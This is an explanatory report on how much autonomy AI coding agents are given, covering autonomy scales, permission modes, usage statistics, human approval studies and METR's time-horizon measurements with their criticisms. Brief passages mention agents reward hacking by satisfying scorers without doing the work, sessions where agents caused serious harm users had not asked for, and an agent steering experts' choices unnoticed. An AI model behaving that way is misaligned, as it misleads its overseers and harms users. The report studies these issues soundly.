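Suppose a coding agent is allowed to edit one project folder and must ask its owner before each edit. If the owner swaps in a stronger model, the agent can repair harder faults, but it still works only in that folder and still asks before each edit. If the owner instead gives the original agent access to the customer database, it is no more skilled and asks just as often, but a mistake the owner approves could destroy customer records. If the owner only turns off the approval requests, the original agent works in the same folder but finishes the whole repair before anyone looks at it.

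Codex has separate settings for permissions and autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, one sets the limits of its sandbox, and the other, the "approval policy", determines when it must ask for approval. Users can combine the two freely. With read-only access and no approval requests, Codex works entirely on its own but cannot change files, which suits unattended automated checks. Another combination lets it edit files but makes it ask before running any command outside a trusted set.

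The three properties affect one another. A weak model gets stuck more often and needs more help, so it is hard to run with much autonomy. Broad permissions let a wrong decision do more harm, which gives the owner a reason to keep requiring approval.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. Their example is an agent that writes a research report, but the table applies the scale to a coding task. An online shop charges some customers sales tax twice, and its programmer wants this fixed.

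| Level | User's role | What happens | What the programmer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer finds the cause and decides on the fix. The agent explains a function or completes a line on request. | Control everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the programmer edits it. The programmer then corrects the tax rule while the agent writes tests. | Change the agent's work or take it over at any time |
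| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the fix. It asks open questions, such as how the shop wants to round the tax on discounted goods. | Give advice, pause the agent, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a rounding rule and writes the fix. It stops only if it needs a password or a sign-off before changing the live shop. | Say yes or no, supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finds the fault, fixes it, tests the fix and puts it live. | Read the log, or use an emergency off-switch |

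An agent stops to ask both consultants and approvers, but a consultant gets an open question and can shape the answer, while an approver gets a decision the agent has already made. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in closed environments where mistakes cannot reach the outside world.

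The scale's single number cannot express both how a user is involved and how often. A programmer who approves 50 commands one by one, without ever discussing the fix, is an approver, which puts the agent at level 4. Yet Feng and colleagues also write that an agent acts with low autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action.

The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision. In its research example, the model, tools and environment are the same at all five levels, and only the developer's choices about the user's role change. A very capable agent can run at a low level of autonomy, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. If this is right, a regulator could limit autonomy without limiting capability.

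One proposal is to issue autonomy certificates. A third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the testing organisation METR, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would run its own tests. A developer who later added a tool that can change a database would have to renew the certificate.

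The proposed test starts with the agent working alone. If it reaches a set pass rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. A stronger model in the same design needs less help and would therefore receive a higher level, which partly undoes the separation that Feng and colleagues argue for.

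### Reading autonomy from the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried assessing autonomy without test runs, by reading the code around the model in ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for making agents. For example, AutoGen's `human_input_mode` setting determines whether an agent seeks a person's input after every step ("always"), only about when to stop ("terminate"), or not at all ("never"). Three researchers rated each application on five attributes. Their agreement is scored on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

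| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Free access to the internet and the local computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
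| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs | None | 0.47 |

Actions and environment are permissions in the sense used here. Cihon and colleagues include them to capture how much impact an agent could have, so restricting an agent to a closed environment lowers its autonomy score even if it never consults anyone. Feng and colleagues keep access to tools separate from autonomy, so the two methods could rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

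Assessing an agent by reading its code is inexpensive and gives a dangerous agent no chance to do harm. The method can also cover many applications early in their development. However, the raters agreed least when scoring actions, partly because developers add their own tools to those the framework provides. Human involvement was also difficult to score. In two of the applications, one subagent consults a person while the others work without human input, but one application scored at the low end for human involvement and the other at the high end.

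Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step, but object that it misses how the agent and user interact. Users can also change the settings, so the code shows the range of autonomy available but not the level in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes, ranging from asking before most edits and commands to running nearly everything without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains how to switch between them during a session with a keyboard shortcut.

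### Levels in commercial products

Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to the 30 products in their 2025 AI Agent Index. They worked from public documents and did not test how the agents behave.

| Type of product | Number | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 1 to 2 while the customer designs the agent, 3 to 5 once it is running |

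A chat application usually carries out one set of actions, then waits for the next message. Ordinary chat is at level 1, but a "deep research" mode in the same window can reach levels 3 to 5. Comet, the browser agent of the search company Perplexity, works on its own once it has a request and gives the user little chance to steer it.

The split in enterprise platforms between set-up and deployment matters most for oversight. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, requires approval for its agents' actions by default when a customer sets them up. Once deployed, an agent can start by itself when a database entry changes and work in the background at level 5. On six of the 13 platforms, deployed agents often handle tasks with no human involvement. An office that bought such a system might remember the careful set-up and overestimate how closely people supervise its agents.

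Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four that act autonomously do not, including HubSpot's and IBM's. Even level 5, the most autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale, includes an off-switch, so these four products, as documented, give the user less control than that level does. They may have stop controls that their makers have not described.

### How much autonomy users grant

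Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two sets of the company's records to find out what people do with these options. The first was interactive Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from beginning to end. The second was a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the public API, which lets other firms' software use Anthropic's models. This sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link the calls into complete runs. Privacy rules kept them from reading the records by hand, so Claude classified them.

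A turn lasts from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth came from a tiny share of very long turns. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

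As users gained experience, they automatically approved the agent's actions more often but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

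That is plausible, since a person who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users do not intervene much more often. They let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the data cannot show whether they were watching. About 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, which has little to do with oversight. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked.

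Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which puts the user in the role of consultant. Another 11% of stops were requests for approval. It is unclear whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

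In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a low share of actions can still mean that many runs include an irreversible one. If an agent makes 100 tool calls to prepare an email and one more to send it, only about 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every run ends with an irreversible action. Counting calls also gives extra weight to software work, which made up nearly half the sample, because agents edit files repeatedly.

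The study covers only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and relies on the company's model to classify its own use. Anthropic could not always distinguish real actions from tests. Automated cryptocurrency trading, for example, scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic did not know whether anyone executed the trades.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, with about 12 when the user seemed expert in the task and five when the user seemed a novice. The users best able to judge the agent's work therefore also let it do more at a time. The data exclude runs without a person present,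 which are a substantial share of use.

Turn length is also a weaker measure of supervision when people run several agents at once, because a person overseeing five agents cannot watch each one closely, even if every turn is short. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) cites OpenAI figures from June 2026 in which 28.6% of the company's own workers regularly oversaw five or more agents in parallel, and only 10.7% kept to one.

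### Do people grant less autonomy than models can handle?

Anthropic concluded from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang": models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that something besides capability, such as growing trust, also lengthened them. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The study also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person that long. The 99.9th percentile turn, by contrast, lasted about 42 minutes.

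The comparison with METR is weak because run time and task difficulty are different quantities. The five hours is the time a human would need, while the 42 minutes is the time the model ran. If an agent finished a five-hour task in 20 minutes, its user would have granted all the autonomy that METR measured, but the records would show a 20-minute turn. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle. A success rate of 50% is also too low for many purposes, so a programmer repairing a payment system, for example, has good reason to hand over smaller pieces.

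The staff data are better evidence that more autonomy can accompany better results. However, the models and the product improved during those months, so people may simply have given the agent more autonomy as it became able to handle it. In that case, autonomy would have kept pace with capability, leaving no overhang.

A fair comparison would also measure the tasks people delegate by how long they would take a person. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), OpenAI has published estimates that 80.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request worth more than 30 minutes of an experienced person's work, and 25.6% had made one worth more than eight hours. A model produced the estimates, which counted requests whether or not they succeeded, and the sample included only people who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Even so, these users do not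 seem generally reluctant to delegate work.

Some overhang probably exists among new users and in fields where few people have tried agents, but its size is unknown. The companies that describe it also sell agents, and The Decoder notes that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI promote a similar story.

### Commercial pressure on approvals

If autonomy is a design decision, a developer can keep approvals in place as its models improve. Anthropic moved away from default approvals in Claude Code during 2026. In March, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called "purposefully conservative". The company then introduced auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. In August it made auto mode the default for its main subscription plans, and by December new interactive sessions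 in the command-line version started in auto mode for all customers.

The change supports Feng and colleagues in one respect, because Anthropic altered the autonomy of an existing product by changing a default. The agent still prompts the user in some cases, such as after three blocked actions in a row, so the user remains an approver but has far fewer decisions to make.

Anthropic's reasons suggest that developers make this decision under pressure from users and competitors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic also advertises that business customers using auto mode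 completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Teams that adopted it may have been more productive already, but a figure like this makes it harder for a competitor to keep interrupting its users. OpenAI offers a similar automatic reviewer as an option in Codex.

Human approvals had not been working well, which makes removing them less alarming. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also grew less attentive, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

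The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with a real database to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. People choose their own mode, however, and may use each for different work. The gap in the experiment is large enough that approval of every command is hard to defend as a strong safeguard. Auto mode still missed about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

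People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they approve a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections were probably about preference rather than safety, but they show that users had considered the plan. This matters for laws that require human oversight, because if a rule required approval for each action, people would mostly approve without thinking about it.

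One weakness of consultation is that the agent can sway the person it consults. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options and, unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

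Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake in any single case. But more than half of the participants considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, even though coin flips had settled most of the analysis behind it. A level 3 agent can therefore consult an expert at every important point and still determine much of the result.

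## How long a task an agent can finish

How much autonomy an agent should have depends partly on how large a job it can finish without help. Many tests of language models do not measure this, because they use software to compare a model's single reply to each question with an answer key. For example, a tester could show a model some code from the online shop in the previous section and ask which line charges sales tax twice.

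An agent repairing the shop's code must first find the faulty line among hundreds of files. It then edits the code, runs the shop's tests, may find that its change has broken the refund page, and decides when the work is finished. A model could correctly answer a question about each of these steps and still fail the task, because each step builds on the results of earlier ones, including any mistakes.

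A task-based test gives the agent a computer, tools and an objective, and lets it work until it stops or reaches a limit. The tester then checks the result, for example by running test purchases through an online shop the agent was asked to repair. The resulting pass rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. In March 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

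### How METR measures a time horizon

The task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person less than a minute and the longest about 30 hours. METR's explanation of its method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, requires each task to be one coherent piece of work with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes the next fault, counts as one task, but a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task because a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour.

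To time the tasks, METR hires professionals who have an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

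The people METR hires have never seen the project. A programmer who maintains the shop's code might fix the tax fault in 20 minutes, while a contractor might need two hours because they have to understand the code first. METR's times correspond to the contractor's, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours.

METR first tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a harness and remove avoidable problems. It then runs the agent six times on every task, with limits on time and tokens. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for this, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR settles the scores.

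### From pass rates to a curve

METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which gives the probability *p* that the agent completes a task:

```
p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (log2 h − log2 t)))
```

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A base-2 logarithm rises by one each time the task's length doubles, so each doubling cuts the odds of success by the same proportion.

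Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 (both invented). Setting *p* to 0.8 gives its 80% horizon:

```
b · (log2 h − log2 t) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.386
log2 h − log2 t       = 1.386 / 0.6   ≈ 2.31
h / t                 = 2^2.31        ≈ 4.96
t                     = 16 / 4.96     ≈ 3.2 hours
```

A user who needs success four times out of five should therefore give this agent tasks only a fifth as long. The same formula gives the rest of the curve:

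| Human time for the task | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 3.2 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 99% | 92% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

Estimates for very high or very low success rates are less trustworthy. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the method's limits that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. If the invented agent improved only on very long tasks, the best fit might change to a 50% horizon of 20 hours and a slope of 0.5. Its 80% horizon would then fall to 2.9 hours, although it had not become worse at any task.

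The curve also does not show why success falls as tasks get longer. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, but they may also contain harder steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tried to separate these causes using METR's public data, which contain 41,629 runs from the original suite and 24,008 from its successor. Its results depend on the assumption that difficulty is distributed the same way for short and long tasks.

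A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time on average, but its chance of success varies widely between tasks of that length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve. Retrying a failed task is therefore less likely to work than the curve suggests.

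An agent's time horizon can also differ widely from the length of time it can run on its own, as the comparison with Claude Code's turn lengths showed, though people often mistake the first for the second. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look things up less. Conversely, an agent with a horizon of a few minutes could run for days if its job was to check millions of documents one by one.

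### Horizons from 2023 to early 2026

The first five estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the 228-task suite in January 2026. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
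| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January figures for recent models are probably a little high. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

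In METR's original data, which covered models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. With the new suite, it doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. A two-year forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. The horizon would grow about 11-fold at the first rate, 48-fold at the second, and nearly 300-fold at the third.

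Part of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new suite better overall but thinks it probably measures a slightly different range of difficulty.

By early 2026 the best agents could do most of the tasks. In January, Cotra forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours. By early March, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, though she did not take that figure literally because there were so few very long tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

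### The update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that capabilities relevant to AI R&D, which is research and development on AI itself, are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR concentrates on AI R&D because agents that could do this work might speed up their own improvement.

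The update added some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. The models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

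In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

A likely reason for the gap is how developers train agents. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring an agent's attempts at a task. Software can score thousands of attempts at a program by running them, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and experts may disagree even then. Agents therefore get much more practice at work with a quick, clear result.

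METR had seen signs of this in earlier work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. For example, an agent's repair of the tax fault could pass every test but leave code that the shop's other programmers cannot maintain.

METR also limited its main conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models, to work that software can check. After testing the model before release, METR (2026) called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR relied mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain.

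Employers and regulators can infer only a limited amount from an agent's time horizon, because it is a poor measure of judgment. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might rewrite a shop's payment system from a precise specification and still be poor at deciding whether the shop needs a new one. That decision could take an experienced manager less time than the rewrite would take a person, so human time is a poor guide to how difficult such different tasks are for an agent.

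### Criticisms of the numbers

The simplest objection is that METR had too few long tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The times for the other 26 are estimates. This is one reason the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end.

A small suite is also easier for a developer to prepare for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 tasks in the original suite took between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, most of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. Because METR had published descriptions of such tasks, a developer could train a model on similar ones and raise its horizon without making it better at other work. OpenAI has said that it works on these skills, but it has commercial reasons to do so anyway. METR keeps some tasks private and tests open models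 only through providers that retain no data. This keeps the exact tasks secret, but not their general subjects.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They let the data determine this relationship and found that difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Improving the horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's formula did.

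This mostly changes the estimates for older models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to rank and space the models well even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. Their warning about the future is more serious, because nobody knows whether difficulty will rise steadily among much longer tasks. If it levels off again there, a small improvement in ability could look like a jump in horizon from days to weeks.

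METR had conceded part of this in its January note, writing that a more flexible curve would be better. It had kept the simple formula partly because it was easy to understand. METR later tried fitting a flexible curve to each model separately, but the results were no better. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one curve shape to all the models together.

A second re-analysis examined the human times. METR's method treats them as exact, although many are averages of a few attempts or estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

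- **Random error:** including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- **Systematic error:** if METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 12 hours could then be about five hours or about 28.
- **Failed attempts:** taking account of people who did not finish raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

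The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model together and leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those times would be too short compared with the rest, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. METR's page suggests that the times may instead be too long, since its contractors lack context and probably take longer than an expert doing similar work in a regular job.

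*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's January data. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR has defended its exponential curve by arguing that it fitted the results for AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that growth showed no sign of slowing. This is a good argument for describing past growth as exponential, but a weaker one for extending the curve by several years.

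Other critics, including the AI publication Transformer in *Against the METR graph*, object that the tasks are unrealistic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR figures from scores on a different index, so the comparison tests forecasts based on METR's chart more than METR's own measurements.

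A 33-fold gap is within the range METR has predicted. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Six leading models also fell short on realistic work. The research group Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for employees, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

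The most useful result for policy is how fast the time horizon has grown on well-specified software tasks, which held up in both re-analyses. A rule that applied to agents with a horizon above, say, 24 hours would be much harder to defend, because a change in how METR measures the time people take could move a model above or below the threshold.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot with the same model

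METR tests agents, so its results do not directly show how the same models would do as chatbots. A model that cannot edit files or run commands would fail most of METR's tasks unless a person carried out its advice. That person would do the harness's work by hand, copying commands into the computer and error messages back into the chat. Together they might well finish the task, but only at the person's pace and with the person present for every step.

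Tools may add little when a task requires only an answer. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, looking up information helped models check facts but not answer questions that drew on several articles. But developers now train models to use tools, so those results are a poor guide to current models.

The harness can also be changed while the model stays the same. When METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the original tasks in both:

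| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The two columns differ most for GPT-4o, by a factor of about 1.5. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with one harness, Vivaria, and METR thinks they were somewhat sensitive to its prompts and set-up. Opus 4.5's horizon was 45 times GPT-4o's when both models ran in Inspect. So once a model has a working harness, replacing the model can change the horizon far more than replacing the harness.

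This comparison covers only two general-purpose harnesses, and a bad one could reduce a model's performance much more. METR also adjusts the set-up for each model before testing, and sometimes uses a commercial harness such as Claude Code or Codex. Its results therefore show what a model can do with a reasonably good harness, and a customer's own software may not be as good.

The model and the harness depend on each other, so assigning each a fixed percentage of an agent's performance would be misleading. Without a harness, Opus 4.5 could not complete the tasks that require changes to a computer, and GPT-4 had a horizon of only 3.5 minutes even with one. Developers also now train models specifically for tool calls and long tasks, which makes the division less clear. For example, the trip-planning skill that Wu and colleagues' small model gained is part of the model, but it would be of little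 use in a chat window without tools.

Outside programmers who can call a model from their own software can turn it into a basic agent with a few lines of code, even if its developer does not sell it as one. A safety test limited to the developer's chat product would miss what the model can do as an agent, so testers need to give it tools even if the developer has not.

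## Reliability, and how agents do on paid work

A 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models, but employers also need a system to be reliable, meaning that it succeeds consistently when it repeats the same or similar tasks.

Reliability matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's errors carry into later steps. Suppose a system planning the trip to Hamburg wrongly notes that the meeting ends on Thursday. A chatbot puts the wrong day in its answer, where the person can see it before buying anything. An agent searches for a train home on Thursday evening, decides no hotel is needed and asks for approval to buy the ticket. Each step makes sense given the one before, so the request looks normal to the person approving it, who has not read the mistaken note.

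### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened in the others, and that one failure ruins the task. The agent has to get every step right, so the probabilities multiply and the whole task succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
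| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually fail a 100-step task, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will usually succeed. Hardly anyone would notice the same difference in single chatbot answers.

Benthall and Clark use this arithmetic to caution against enthusiasm about agents. At 90% per step, a four-step task succeeds only 66% of the time, so a model's accuracy on single tasks is not enough to validate a product that chains them. But by the same arithmetic, an agent making hundreds of tool calls should almost never finish its task, and the best agents often do.

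One reason is that agents can correct themselves. Let *r* be the share of its errors that an agent notices and repairs before they do harm. With 99% success per step and 90% of errors repaired:

```
error left per step    = (1 − p) · (1 − r) = 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.001
success over 100 steps = (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.90
```

This agent does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right the first time, so it can take 693 steps, rather than 69, before its chance of success falls to 50%. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributed their growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. That fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that reinforcement learning helped a small model most just after an error. However, some errors can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

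Independence is a poor assumption, because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps at once. Two agents can both get 99% of their steps right but complete very different shares of their 100-step tasks. An agent that makes its errors at random completes 37%, while one that gets every step wrong on one task in a hundred and every step right on the rest completes 99%. When errors cluster like this, the formula is too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic if *p* comes from tests of single steps, because an agent late in a long task has to work with the mistakes already in its context.

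### The constant-failure-rate model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that applies the same idea to time. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, much as a radioactive substance decays. If *h* is the 50% horizon:

```
success(t) = 2^(−t / h)
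0.8        = 2^(−t / h)
t / h      = log2(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.32
```

The 80% horizon should therefore be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but a 99% horizon of only about 10 minutes. METR fits a separate slope for each agent, which lets these ratios vary, so its results can test Ord's model.

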